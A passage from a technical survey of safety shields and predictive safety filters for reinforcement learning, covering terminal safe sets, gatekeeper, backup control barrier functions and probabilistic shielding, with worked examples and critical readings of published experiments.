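Finally, the check has to finish on time. If the shield is still simulating when the agent must act, it can't allow the agent's action, which may lead to a state from which the backup policy can't recover. Bastani sets a time limit and counts an unfinished check as failed. The shield then executes the backup policy, which is safe because the current state is already recoverable. This works only if the backup policy can produce an action immediately. A policy that needs a long optimisation before it can brake would need its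 own fallback.

### Finding a terminal safe set

The winning region would be the best terminal safe set, but a much smaller set can be enough because the recovery policy extends the region where the agent can act.

The simplest backup policy for many vehicles is to stop. *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) considers several robots moving among fixed obstacles. The terminal set contains the states in which all robots are at rest without touching anything, and each robot's recovery policy is to brake as hard as possible. Without a recovery policy, the shield would accept only actions that lead directly to rest, so a robot at rest could never start moving. The braking vehicle has the same problem when $H=1$ and the terminal set contains only stopped states.

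With several robots, a shield doesn't have to stop all of them when one is in danger. The shield by Zhang and colleagues first makes only that robot brake, then repeats the simulation. In their illustration, the middle one of three robots brakes for an obstacle. The robot on its right would now run into it, so the shield makes that robot brake too. All three robots can then recover, and the one on the left continues its task. The proof still applies because it requires only that the joint state after the next step be recoverable.

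A stopped system is at one kind of equilibrium, a state in which the system stays if the controller holds the right action. Bastani also mentions a walking robot standing upright, a hovering quadcopter and a swimming robot treading water. Some equilibria are unstable. A pole balanced on a cart stays up if it is perfectly vertical and still, but the slightest push makes it fall. For an unstable equilibrium, the terminal safe set has to include a region around the equilibrium, and a controller has to correct small deviations.

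Suppose a number $x$ measures how far a balanced stick leans, and the stick has fallen once $|x|$ exceeds 3. The lean doubles at each step, but a controller can push the stick by up to 1 in either direction:

$$x' = 2x + u, \qquad -1 \le u \le 1.$$

The linear controller $u = -1.5x$ halves the lean at each step, because $2x - 1.5x = 0.5x$. The states with $|x| \le 2/3$ form a terminal safe set, since from each of them the controller keeps the push within its limits and brings the stick closer to upright.

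Further out, the recovery policy pushes back as hard as it can, which turns a lean of $x > 0$ into $2x - 1$. From 0.9 the stick moves to 0.8 and then to 0.6, which lies in the terminal set. A lean of 0.9 is therefore recoverable with $H=3$. From a lean of more than 1, even the strongest push isn't enough, and the stick eventually falls. With horizon $H$, the recoverable states are those with

$$|x| \le 1 - \frac{1}{3 \cdot 2^{H-1}}.$$

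This limit is 0.67 for $H=1$ and 0.92 for $H=3$. The winning region reaches 1, so two steps of a crude recovery policy cover most of it. A lean of exactly 1 is in the winning region but never recoverable, because the strongest push can hold the lean at 1 but not reduce it.

For systems with more variables, Bastani uses a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard linear controller that minimises a quadratic cost. He applies it to a linear approximation of the dynamics near the equilibrium. If $x$ is now the vector of deviations from the equilibrium, the regulator's total future cost under that approximation has the form $V(x) = x^\top P x$, where $P$ is a matrix. He then looks for a number $\varepsilon$ such that every state with $V(x) \le \varepsilon$ is safe and satisfies

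$$V(x') \le V(x),$$

where $x'$ is the next state under the regulator and the original, nonlinear dynamics. If both conditions hold, a system that starts with $V \le \varepsilon$ never gets above that value and so never leaves the set.

The conditions must hold at infinitely many states, but for polynomial dynamics and a safe region bounded by flat faces, they reduce to showing that certain polynomials are never negative. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares can't be negative, and a computer can search for such sums efficiently. The search may miss a larger valid set, but any set it returns meets the conditions.

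### When no terminal set is at hand

The winning region is itself a terminal safe set, so a terminal safe set exists whenever there is some state from which the agent can stay safe forever. Sometimes there is no such state, as in the example of the vehicle with the faster lorry behind it.

Often, a terminal safe set exists but nobody has worked it out. An aeroplane could use a holding circuit, but only in clear airspace. For a car in traffic that might not brake for it, the terminal set "stopped" gives only passive safety, which means the car will be stationary in any collision but could still be hit.

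In an unfamiliar building, a robot's safe states depend on obstacles it discovers along the way. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* proposes a neural network for this case. The network learns from safety games solved in advance to estimate which states still allow a safe continuation, given the obstacles the robot has detected. A planner uses these states as its terminal set. In simulations and hardware tests, the planner avoided collisions better with the learned sets than with geometric or hand-designed rules, particularly when its horizon was short. This is expected, since safety depends more on the terminal set when the lookahead is short.

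The network outputs only a non-negative correction, which the method subtracts from a directly computed quantity such as the distance to the obstacle, so the network can't cause a detected obstacle to be treated as free space. But if the correction is too small, the safe set can still contain dead ends, and the proof of recursive feasibility no longer applies.

### The cart-pole experiment

Bastani tested his method on a simulated cart-pole, in which the agent balances a pole by accelerating the cart left or right. The task was to move the cart to the right at a set speed while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of vertical.

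The agent and the recovery policy were both small neural networks, trained on 200-step runs. The terminal safe set came from the LQR method, and the shield had a horizon of 100. Bastani compared this shield with the agent alone and with a shield that had no recovery policy, over 100 random runs.

In runs of 200 steps, the agent stayed safe throughout with no shield, with the full shield, and with a shield that had no recovery policy. It travelled furthest with no shield and the shortest distance with the shield that had no recovery policy, because that shield couldn't take the cart far from equilibrium. In these runs, both shields reduced the distance travelled without improving safety.

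Bastani then lengthened the runs to 1,000 steps without retraining the networks. Both shields remained completely safe, while the unshielded agent's safety probability dropped to essentially zero. He defines this probability as the share of visited states that are safe. But if the agent was still safe for the first 200 steps, that share would be at least 20%, so the figure probably counts whole runs instead. Either way, the agent had learned to drive in a way that worked only for the length of its training runs.

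The experiment is encouraging, but it covers a single system in simulation, and the theoretical guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it. The cart-pole's dynamics aren't polynomial, so Bastani verified the terminal set with a polynomial approximation, which he considers very accurate. The regulator also always steers toward the equilibrium at the cart's current position, so its target moves with the cart. The published proof doesn't address whether the system stays in the verified region when the target changes.

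### Searching for a backup plan

Control engineers developed a closely related method, the predictive safety filter, from model predictive control. A model predictive controller plans several steps ahead, executes the first action and plans again. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) used this kind of planning to check a learned controller's actions in linear systems. Bastani presents his method as a way to extend such checks to nonlinear dynamics.

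In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) likewise move to nonlinear systems, but they keep the search for a plan. If the agent requests action $a$ in state $s_0$, their filter solves the following problem:

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_H} \lVert a_1 - a \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad s_i = f(s_{i-1}, a_i), \quad s_1, \dots, s_H \text{ are safe}, \quad s_H \in S_f.$$

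The filter then executes $a_1$. If the agent's action starts a safe plan into the terminal set, the minimum is zero and the filter leaves the action unchanged. Otherwise, the filter executes the closest action that starts such a plan.

Schoellig and colleagues describe model predictive shielding as a simulation-based variant of this filter. Both methods require a route into a terminal safe set. The filter searches for one, while the shield tests a single candidate. Suppose a robot is too close to a pillar to stop but could steer around it and stop in the open space behind it. The filter can find this route, whereas a shield whose backup policy only brakes would have kept the robot from getting so close.

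The filter can also make smaller corrections than the shield. When the braking vehicle at (7, 2) requests more speed, the shield in the earlier example brakes to speed 1. It then allows the next request, so on a long road the speed alternates between 2 and 1. A filter with the same horizon and terminal set would hold the speed at 2, because holding is the permitted action closest to the request.

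This approach requires a harder computation. According to Schoellig and colleagues, the filter has to solve a nonconvex optimisation problem if the dynamics are nonlinear. A solver for such a problem can get stuck and fail to find a plan that exists. Some later methods combine the two approaches. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) test the agent's action with a fixed backup policy but plan the recovery if the action fails the test. The gatekeeper method, which Kim and colleagues also review, searches for the latest safe moment to switch to the backup.

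If the terminal set is invariant, recursive feasibility follows as before, because the old plan can be extended by one more step inside the set. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (2024) uses this argument to show that the constraints hold at all times. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) points out that the states from which the filter can find a plan therefore form a safe set, without anyone having to compute it. It also adds a way to bring the system back if it starts outside this set or a disturbance pushes it out.

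Wabersich and Zeilinger place a weaker condition on the terminal set. A known controller must keep the system safe forever from every state in the set, but the system may leave the set along the way. Because of this, the old plan may have no valid extension, and the filter may find no new full-length plan. The filter then searches for a plan one step shorter, which exists because the rest of the old plan is one. If full-length planning keeps failing, the horizon shrinks until the system reaches the terminal set, where the known controller takes over.

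Their test was a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging down, at 0 degrees, to standing upright, at 180. It could swing no further than 185 degrees on one side and 60 on the other. The terminal set contained states within 30 degrees of hanging down with an angular speed of at most 30 degrees per second. In this set the controller applied no torque. A pendulum at 30 degrees that is still rising leaves the set, which is why the weaker condition matters here.

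With a horizon of 20 steps, the agent learned to swing the pendulum up within 8 attempts, or 30 seconds of simulated time, and never broke the limits, while the same learning policy without the filter did. The example is small, but the target lies only 5 degrees from the limit and far from the terminal set, so the filter could not protect the pendulum just by keeping it near the bottom.

A filter with a short horizon can block many harmless actions, because it rejects any action after which the system can't reach the terminal set within that horizon. Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control*, name short horizons and uncertain models as the main causes of overly cautious intervention. They use earlier backup plans to enlarge the terminal set while the system is running. This works in a deterministic system with an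 exact model because every state on a successful plan has a known safe route into the old terminal set, so a later plan can end at any of these states. Their version allows for disturbances in linear systems, and they illustrate it on examples with up to 16 state variables.

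## Reducing unnecessary intervention by backup-based shields

A longer horizon or a larger terminal set makes a backup-based shield intervene less often, but neither helps if the backup policy leads somewhere unsafe. The shield tests whether the backup manoeuvre would work after the agent's next action, not whether the agent would stay safe if it carried on, so it can override an agent that was in no danger. Kim and colleagues call this problem "safety evaluation on backup".

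Suppose the braking vehicle, now with a top speed of 3, approaches a railway crossing that covers positions 5 to 9. It may drive over the crossing but must never stop on it. The backup policy is to brake, and the terminal safe set contains the states in which the vehicle is stopped off the crossing. The agent is at position 0, driving at speed 3, and proposes to keep that speed. The table shows where the vehicle would stop if the backup policy took over later.

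| Steps the agent continues | Position when braking starts | Position where the vehicle stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 6, on the crossing |
| 2 | 6 | 9, on the crossing |
| 3 | 9 | 12 |

A model predictive shield checks only the one-step row, so it brakes. A longer horizon doesn't change this, because the vehicle would still stop at position 6. If the agent keeps choosing to accelerate, the vehicle eventually stops at position 4 and stays there. To cross, it would need a single action that moves its stopping point from 4 or less to 10 or more, but no action moves it by more than 5.

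### Switching to the backup later

The gatekeeper method, which Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022) introduced in *gatekeeper*, also considers the later rows. At each decision it does the following:

1. It simulates the agent's own policy for $j$ steps and then the backup policy.
2. It counts $j$ as valid if every state on the way is safe and the path ends in the terminal safe set.
3. It looks for the largest valid $j$, up to a limit $M$.
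4. If it finds a valid $j$ of at least 1, it lets the agent act. Otherwise the backup policy takes over.

With $M=3$, gatekeeper finds that $j=3$ is valid and lets the vehicle drive across. With $M=2$, it brakes, as the model predictive shield does.

One step later the vehicle is at position 3, where braking would stop it on the crossing. This state isn't recoverable, so the earlier proof of recursive feasibility doesn't apply. The vehicle is safe only because it has a complete plan to drive on for two more steps and then brake.

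In *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025), the system stores the last valid plan and replaces it only when it finds a new valid one. If the search fails, the system follows the stored plan, which ends in a terminal safe set. So if there is a valid plan at the start, there is one at every later step.

Kim and colleagues describe a version that stores only the switching time. If a new search finds no valid $j$ above 0, the backup policy takes over immediately. This is harmless when the agent's policy is fixed and the model is exact, because the rest of the old plan is then one of the candidates in the new search.

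But a learning agent may change its policy between steps. Suppose the agent prefers to brake at position 3. Every candidate plan now stops the vehicle at position 6, so the search fails, and the backup policy stops it there too. The stored plan would have carried the vehicle across. For an agent that is still learning or explores at random, the shield should therefore store the planned actions, not just the time to switch.

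Gatekeeper therefore does not reduce safety if the shield can carry out the stored plan and the model stays accurate over the longer path. However, it requires simulating the agent as well as the environment, and it may have to simulate many paths instead of one.

### States in which a filter leaves the agent alone

Kim and colleagues compare safety filters by their *filter-inactive sets*. A filter's set contains all states in which it executes exactly the action the agent chose, so a filter with a larger set intervenes in fewer states.

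For a fixed backup policy, terminal set and number of backup steps, let $V_j$ be the set of states in which $j$ is a valid switching time. The model predictive shield tests only $j=1$, while gatekeeper accepts any valid $j$ from 1 to $M$. Their filter-inactive sets are therefore

$$I_{\text{MPS}} = V_1 \quad\text{and}\quad I_{\text{GK}} = V_1 \cup V_2 \cup \dots \cup V_M.$$

The first lies inside the second whenever $M \ge 1$. In this sense, model predictive shielding is the special case of gatekeeper with $M=1$.

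The result compares decisions made in the same state. It doesn't prove that gatekeeper intervenes less often over a whole run, because the two methods may lead the agent to different states.

### Backup control barrier functions

The third method in the comparison makes smaller corrections. A control barrier function $h$ assigns each state a number that is at least 0 in a safe region and negative outside it. A filter then keeps $h$ from falling too fast. It picks the action closest to the agent's choice that satisfies

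$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The less margin remains, the more slowly the system may use it up. At $h=0$ the margin may not shrink at all.

The difficulty is finding an $h$ for which some available action always satisfies this condition. The distance to a wall doesn't work, because a fast vehicle close to the wall can't stop the distance from shrinking. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, present a solution that derives $h$ from a backup policy. Let $\varphi_\tau(s)$ be the state that the backup policy reaches from $s$ after time $\tau$. Then

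$$h(s) = \min\Big\{ \min_{0 \le \tau \le T} m(\varphi_\tau(s)),\; m_f(\varphi_T(s)) \Big\},$$

where $m$ measures how far a state is from being unsafe and $m_f$ how far it is inside the terminal set. So $h$ is the smallest margin on the backup path, and it is at least 0 exactly when the state is recoverable.

The backup policy's action always meets the condition. Following the backup path leaves the rest of it unchanged, so its margins don't shrink. At the end of the path, the condition holds if the designer chooses a suitable $\alpha$ for the terminal set.

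For a vehicle that brakes in front of a wall, $h$ is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. At 4 metres per second, a vehicle that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 4 metres to stop. With $\alpha(h)=h$, the filter limits its acceleration as follows.

| Distance to the wall | Margin $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 6 | 1 |
| 8 m | 4 | 0 |
| 6 m | 2 | −1 |
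| 4 m | 0 | −2, full braking |

At 6 metres the filter already brakes at half strength, although the vehicle could coast a little longer and still stop. A model predictive shield with a short update interval would wait until almost the last moment and then brake fully. A steeper $\alpha$ also delays the intervention.

The barrier filter doesn't solve the problem at the crossing, because it too keeps the system in states from which the backup policy works immediately. It also needs more information about the model, since it uses derivatives of the dynamics to calculate how a small change in the current state would alter the whole backup path. In practice it checks the condition at only a finite number of points on the path, and the designer has to allow for the error between them.

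A better backup can make all three methods intervene less often. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) enlarges the terminal set by calculating a region from which a controller can reach it. *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* (2025) lets the backup policy's target change over time instead of fixing it in advance.

### How gatekeeper compares with the barrier filter

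Kim and colleagues also prove a result about gatekeeper and the barrier filter, for the same backup policy, terminal set and backup duration:

> If the barrier filter does not intervene in a recoverable state or in any recoverable state close enough to it, gatekeeper does not intervene in that state either.

From such a state, the system can run for a short time before the barrier filter intervenes. Until then, it behaves as it would under the agent alone, and the filter guarantees that it stays in recoverable states. The backup policy therefore still works at the end of this time, so that is a valid time to switch.

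The proof assumes that the agent's policy is continuous in the state. It also excludes states on the boundary of the barrier filter's inactive set, where the filter may have to intervene an instant later. Finally, it assumes that gatekeeper can switch after an arbitrarily short time, but the implemented version tries only multiples of its update interval. If every valid switching time is shorter than that interval, the implementation finds none of them.

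The proof uses only short delays, so it doesn't show how much gatekeeper gains from long ones. Kim and colleagues study this in simulations. In the simplest simulation, a robot passes a round obstacle on one side, but its backup policy leads to a line on the other side. The barrier filter and the model predictive shield reject many states from which the robot could pass the obstacle first and then switch to the backup policy. Gatekeeper accepts visibly more of these states.

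In the second simulation, a robot drives along a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway sweeps through it repeatedly at twice the robot's top speed. The backup policy takes the robot to a pocket in the side wall. With the barrier filter or the model predictive shield, the robot retreats to the pocket whenever the obstacle approaches and never reaches its goal. With gatekeeper, the robot retreats there once and then drives on.

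The third simulation is on a five-lane motorway. The car's own lane is clear, another vehicle is in the next lane, and the backup policy moves the car to an empty lane beyond that vehicle. Gatekeeper lets the car drive straight on, while the other two methods make it change lanes unnecessarily.

| Task | Filter | Agent in control | Reached the goal | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | Barrier filter | 28.8% | no | 10.33 ms |
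| Hallway | Model predictive shield | 55.3% | no | 1.31 ms |
| Hallway | Gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 10.86 ms |
| Motorway | Barrier filter | 60.8% | yes | 27.90 ms |
| Motorway | Model predictive shield | 67.5% | yes | 2.64 ms |
| Motorway | Gatekeeper | 100% | yes | 3.63 ms |

Gatekeeper can test the switching times in parallel, which cut its time in the hallway to 1.30 ms.

These gains are large, but each figure averages only five trials, and Panagou helped develop gatekeeper and write the comparison. The tasks also suit the method, because in each one something temporarily blocks the route to the backup. Gatekeeper's advantage would be much smaller if the vehicle could safely stop at any time.

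The longer check also requires the model to predict further ahead. In the hallway, gatekeeper simulates up to 10 seconds of the agent's policy and 12 seconds of the backup policy, so it needs the obstacle's position for up to 22 seconds, compared with about 12 for the model predictive shield. However, Kim and colleagues point out that if the search horizon is too short or the tested times are too far apart, gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding.

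### What a late switch gives up

Letting the agent continue for as long as possible before switching may lead to a long detour, so Agrawal and Panagou choose the switching time that minimizes the system's deviation from the agent's planned path. They measure this deviation by a cost $L$ that is zero when the system follows that path.

Up to the switching time $t_s$ the system follows the agent's plan, so the cost is zero. After that it deviates. The total cost up to the end of the plan, at time $t_e$, is therefore

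$$\int_{t_s}^{t_e} L \, dt.$$

No safe plan has a negative cost, so gatekeeper's cost exceeds that of the best safe plan ending in the terminal set by at most this amount. The system can calculate this limit while it runs. If the limit is small, a full search over all plans isn't worth the effort. A large limit may mean that the backup path is poor, but it can also arise because the agent's plan was so dangerous that every safe plan deviates far from it.

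Agrawal and Panagou tested the method on three simulated aircraft flying in formation past 24 weapons engagement zones. The aircraft can't stop, so their terminal set is the leader's path, which a planner had already found to be safe. A follower that comes too close to a zone joins and follows this path.

Only gatekeeper kept all the aircraft out of the zones. It needed 3.61 seconds of computation for the whole flight, compared with 302.65 seconds for an optimiser that searched for complete trajectories, and the deviations from the planned formation were similar. A filter based on barrier functions took 9.49 seconds and failed to keep the aircraft out, but its barrier functions came directly from the zones rather than from a backup policy, so the result isn't evidence against backup barrier functions. The test ignored collisions between the aircraft, and gatekeeper's guarantee lasts only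 until the leader's path ends.

### Planning a recovery that earns reward

Dynamic model predictive shielding, by Banerjee and colleagues, uses the same test as the ordinary shield, but when an action fails the test, it uses a planner to choose the recovery. A robot heading for an obstacle can then steer around it instead of just stopping.

The planner looks $n$ steps ahead for actions $a_0, \dots, a_n$ that maximise

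$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i R(s_i,a_i) + \gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n),$$

with the condition that the plan passes only through recoverable states. The shield executes the first action and then repeats the whole procedure.

The first part of this objective is the reward during the plan. The second part uses the agent's learned value function $Q$, which estimates the return from taking an action in a state and continuing from there. Suppose two routes around an obstacle earn the same reward within the planning horizon, but the right one later leads through a puddle that reduces the reward. The planner can still choose the left route because $Q$ is lower at the end of the plan that goes right.

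Errors in $Q$ can't make the robot unsafe, because $Q$ only ranks plans that already satisfy the safety condition. If the planner finds no plan, the backup policy takes over. The method is therefore just as safe as ordinary model predictive shielding, though it uses more computation. It still assumes a deterministic environment and an exact model, and the planner needs access to the reward for each step.

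The agent also learns from the planner's actions. Banerjee and colleagues record a large penalty for each action that fails the test, along with the outcome of the action the shield executed instead. The agent can thus learn to avoid the blocked action and to find a route around the obstacle.

### The claimed bound on lost reward

Banerjee and colleagues use *recovery regret* to measure the reward lost to recovery. When the shield replaces the agent's action in state $s$ with $a$, the loss is $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$, the best achievable return from $s$ minus the return from taking $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. The recovery regret is the average of this loss over the states the agent visits, counting zero where the shield doesn't intervene.

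They claim that the loss in each state satisfies

$$V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a) \le 2B\gamma^n + \varepsilon,$$

where $B$ is the largest error in $Q$ at any state reachable in $n$ steps, and $\varepsilon$ is the amount by which the planner falls short of the best plan under its own objective. The error counts twice because $Q$ may overrate the end of the chosen plan and underrate the end of the best one. With enough search $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, so if $B$ has a fixed limit, the loss shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^n$. Bounded rewards, a continuous $Q$ and a closed and bounded set of states and actions are enough to limit $B$.

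This exponential decline can be slow. With $\gamma = 0.99$, planning 5 steps ahead reduces the bound by only 5%, and halving it takes 69 steps. For short plans, the accuracy of $Q$ matters far more than their length.

The proof also has a gap, because it compares the planner's choice with the best course of action but doesn't establish that this course passes only through recoverable states. That condition fails at the railway crossing, where the best course is to keep driving at speed 3 but position 3 isn't recoverable by braking. The planner therefore has to brake even if $Q$ is perfect, and the vehicle doesn't get across for any value of $n$. The bound needs the extra assumption that the best course satisfies the safety condition.

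### Results on moving gates

Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on 13 simulated tasks with $n=5$. In the five tasks without moving obstacles, neither their shield nor the ordinary one intervened in the final tests. The other eight combine four tasks with two kinds of robot, one that can accelerate in any direction and one with two driven wheels. In the hardest task, the goal lies inside two thick rotating walls, and the robot has to pass through a moving gap in each.

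The table compares ordinary model predictive shielding (MPS) with the dynamic version (DMPS) on some of these tasks.

| Task and robot | Interventions per run, MPS | Interventions per run, DMPS | Return, MPS | Return, DMPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gate, any direction | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Moving obstacles, any direction | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| Moving obstacles, two wheels | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
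| Two thick gates, any direction | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Two thick gates, two wheels | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

The average number of interventions across all eight tasks falls from 90 to 21, which fits the paper's claim of a 76% reduction. The claim of 29% higher returns doesn't follow from the published average returns, which rise from 7.3 to 11.9.

Both methods use the same test for intervening, so the reduction in interventions must come from what the agents learn and where they go. With the ordinary shield, an agent that heads straight for the goal meets a wall, the backup policy pushes it back, and the agent tries again. In many tasks, this shield intervened more often as training went on, because the agent explored less and took the direct route more consistently.

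Banerjee and colleagues varied the planning horizon in only one task, the two thick gates, and found that a short plan was enough. Planning 5 steps ahead worked much better than planning 1. The agent learned faster with 9 steps than with 5, but eventually reached the same performance with either. Their unoptimised code took about 0.4 seconds to plan at each step where the shield intervened.

### Choosing among safe actions in a changed grid world

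*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) applies a similar idea to environments with finitely many states. The Dyna-Q algorithm keeps a table of $Q$ values and updates it from both real and simulated experience. The shield is for an agent that has finished training and must act in a slightly different environment.

The method starts with a safety controller that can list safe actions in every state from which safety is possible. Jin and colleagues assume that the designer supplies this controller. Their shield uses it as follows:

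1. It checks whether the agent's preferred actions stay within the controller's safe set over the next few steps.
2. If they don't, it makes a temporary copy of the $Q$ table for the states the agent could reach in that time.
3. It simulates many moves from these states, replaces each unsafe one with a safe one, and updates the copy with the results.
4. It chooses the action with the highest value in the updated copy, apart from an occasional random choice, and checks it against the safety controller once more.

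The shield discards the copy after the decision, so a temporary obstacle doesn't spoil what the agent learned in training. It intervenes earlier than an ordinary shield, which waits until the next action is unsafe. The benefit is therefore better replacement actions rather than fewer interventions.

In one experiment, the agent learned a route across an open grid, and the researchers then blocked the route with a row of obstacles. A shield that replaced unsafe actions with "stop" left the agent stuck in front of them. The predictive shield with $H=1$ kept the agent safe but trapped it in a loop, while with $H=2$ the agent found a way around. Over six starting positions, its paths averaged 6.2% longer than the shortest path with $H=2$ and 4.6% longer with $H=3$. Jin and colleagues attribute the remaining detours to the random choices they include to help the agent escape loops.

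The shorter path required more computation, as the time per step rose from 1.15 seconds with $H=2$ to 1.76 seconds with $H=3$. Retraining the agent in the changed grid gave the shortest path and took only 0.72 seconds per step, but it required new training runs.

In a second experiment, a gate on the agent's route stayed closed until the third step. With the simple shield, the agent waited at the gate and took the shortest possible time, while with the predictive shield it took about 5% longer at $H=3$. If the gate had stayed closed until step 7 or later, going around would have been faster, but the simple shield would still have kept the agent waiting.

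The search can't make the agent less safe, because the safety controller checks every action. With its short horizon, the search can choose a good route but can't establish that the route is safe.

Jin and colleagues argue that the method finds the best safe route if the environment is static, the model is complete and the horizon is long enough to include every state the agent can reach. Meeting the last condition gives up the advantage of a short lookahead. Moving obstacles are even harder to handle because a shield with a hard guarantee has to avoid every cell an obstacle could occupy. An obstacle that moves at most one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of a 7-by-7 grid.

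## Lookahead when outcomes are random

An obstacle could be in any of 25 cells but is usually in one of a few. A shield with a hard guarantee can't take these probabilities into account, so it blocks every action if each has even a remote chance of leading to an unsafe state within the horizon.

Suppose the braking vehicle has worn brakes, and each attempt to brake has a 10% chance of leaving its speed unchanged for that step. Everything else works reliably, and a stopped vehicle stays stopped. At (3, 1), four failures in a row would make the vehicle crash, so with $H=4$ even braking is not H-safe, although the chance of this happening is only 1 in 10,000.

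### The lowest achievable risk

In a random environment, a shield can instead compute how likely a violation is. Let $v_k(s)$ be the lowest probability of a violation within $k$ steps that any strategy can achieve from state $s$. For an unsafe state, $v_k(s)=1$ for every $k$. For a safe state, the values follow from

$$v_0(s) = 0, \qquad v_k(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, v_{k-1}(s').$$

The shield works backwards. It gives every safe state on the frontier a risk of 0, then computes the risk one step earlier, and so on until it reaches the current state. At each step it averages over what the environment may do and takes the minimum over what the agent may do. The risk of the action under test is

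$$p_H(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, v_{H-1}(s').$$

For example, accelerating at (3, 1) takes the vehicle to (1, 2). If the brakes then fail, it crashes. If they work, it reaches (0, 1), where a second failure would crash it. The risk is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The table gives the risk of each action at (3, 1).

| Action | $H=1$ | $H=2$ | $H=3$ | $H=4$ or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01% |
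| Keep speed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Accelerate | 0 | 10% | 19% | 19% |

In a model with finitely many states, an action is H-safe exactly when $p_H(s,a)=0$, so the worst-case check is a special case of this one. A longer horizon can raise an action's risk but never lower it.

An infinite horizon is often useless when outcomes are random. If every strategy carries at least some fixed risk of a violation at each step, a violation is certain in the long run, so every action has a risk of 1. Könighofer and colleagues give this as one reason to use a finite horizon. Another is that model errors can add up over time.

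### Relative and absolute thresholds

The shield still needs a threshold for acceptable risk. An absolute threshold $\lambda$ allows an action if $p_H(s,a) \le \lambda$. The relative threshold from the discussion of dead ends allows it if $\delta \cdot p_H(s,a)$ is at most the lowest risk of any action available in $s$.

At (3, 1) with $H=4$, an absolute threshold of 1% lets the vehicle brake or keep its speed. A relative threshold with $\delta=0.5$ allows only braking, because keeping the speed is ten times as risky as braking, even though its risk is just 0.1%. If some action has no risk, the relative threshold blocks every action that has any, for all $\delta>0$. The relative threshold is more lenient in dangerous states. If the safest action has a 40% risk, $\delta=0.5$ also allows an action with an 80% risk.

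An absolute threshold doesn't become lenient in this way, but it may block every action. For this reason, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) used only a relative threshold in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, the original version of their work on Snake. The 2022 version also offers an absolute threshold, because its shield can fall back on the safest action when every action is blocked.

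Some relative thresholds compare the chances of staying safe instead of the chances of a violation. Cano Córdoba gives an example where the threshold is 0.6 and the best action has a 75% chance of staying safe. The absolute rule requires at least a 60% chance of staying safe, while the relative rule accepts 0.6 × 75% = 45%. If the best action were perfectly safe, the relative rule would still accept a 40% risk of a violation, whereas a rule that compares violation probabilities would accept none.

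Both kinds of threshold need transition probabilities. These may come from a known model or from estimates that improve as data comes in, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

### Using the time between decisions

A robot that has just entered a corridor has no decisions to make until it reaches the other end. The online shield of Könighofer and colleagues uses this time to prepare for the next junction.

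The robot shares a map with other moving agents, such as transporters in a factory. At each junction, these agents choose their next corridor at random, with probabilities that the designer supplies or learns from observation. They are part of a random environment, not opponents who always make the most harmful move.

The shield needs a verdict only in decision states, in which the robot has finished its last corridor and must choose another. It proceeds as follows:

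1. When the robot enters a corridor, the shield starts building a small Markov decision process from the current state.
2. Until the robot reaches the next junction, only the other agents make decisions. The model branches over their choices and arrives at several possible decision states, each with its own probability.
3. From there, the model follows all the agents for another $h$ turns.
4. For each corridor that the robot could take next, the shield computes the lowest probability of a violation if the robot takes that corridor and then acts as safely as possible.
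5. When the robot arrives, the shield blocks the corridors that fail the threshold.

Every state in the model records how many turns have passed, so the model has no loops and a single backward pass is enough. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between any two neighbouring junctions, so that the lookahead reaches the end of each corridor the shield assesses.

A corridor's risk value averages over everything the other agents may do before the robot arrives, so it can be misleading by then. Suppose that a transporter has a 10% chance of turning into corridor A, where a collision would then be certain, and that the corridor is otherwise harmless. Its risk is 10%, so a shield with an absolute threshold of 20% allows the corridor, even if the robot can now see the transporter coming through it.

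The shield can fix this by recomputing the values after each decision by another agent, if there is enough time. Recomputing can be fast because the transition probabilities haven't changed, so the shield can reuse earlier results. A corridor with a risk of 0 needs no update, since it is safe whatever the other agents do.

### Two-player Snake

In the version of Snake that Könighofer and colleagues used, each player steers a snake through corridors. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake. The shield is meant to keep the agent's snake from running into the other snake or its own body.

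They timed 200 shield computations for horizons from 10 to 29.

| Horizon $h$ | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 17 | under 1 second | under 1 second |
| 20 | under 1 second | about 3 seconds |
| Close to 30 | over 10 seconds | minutes |

Computation time grew exponentially with the horizon, because each extra junction within the horizon multiplies the possible paths. The length of the snakes made little difference because the shield models only what both snakes can do in the near future, although the number of possible positions in the whole game grows exponentially with their length.

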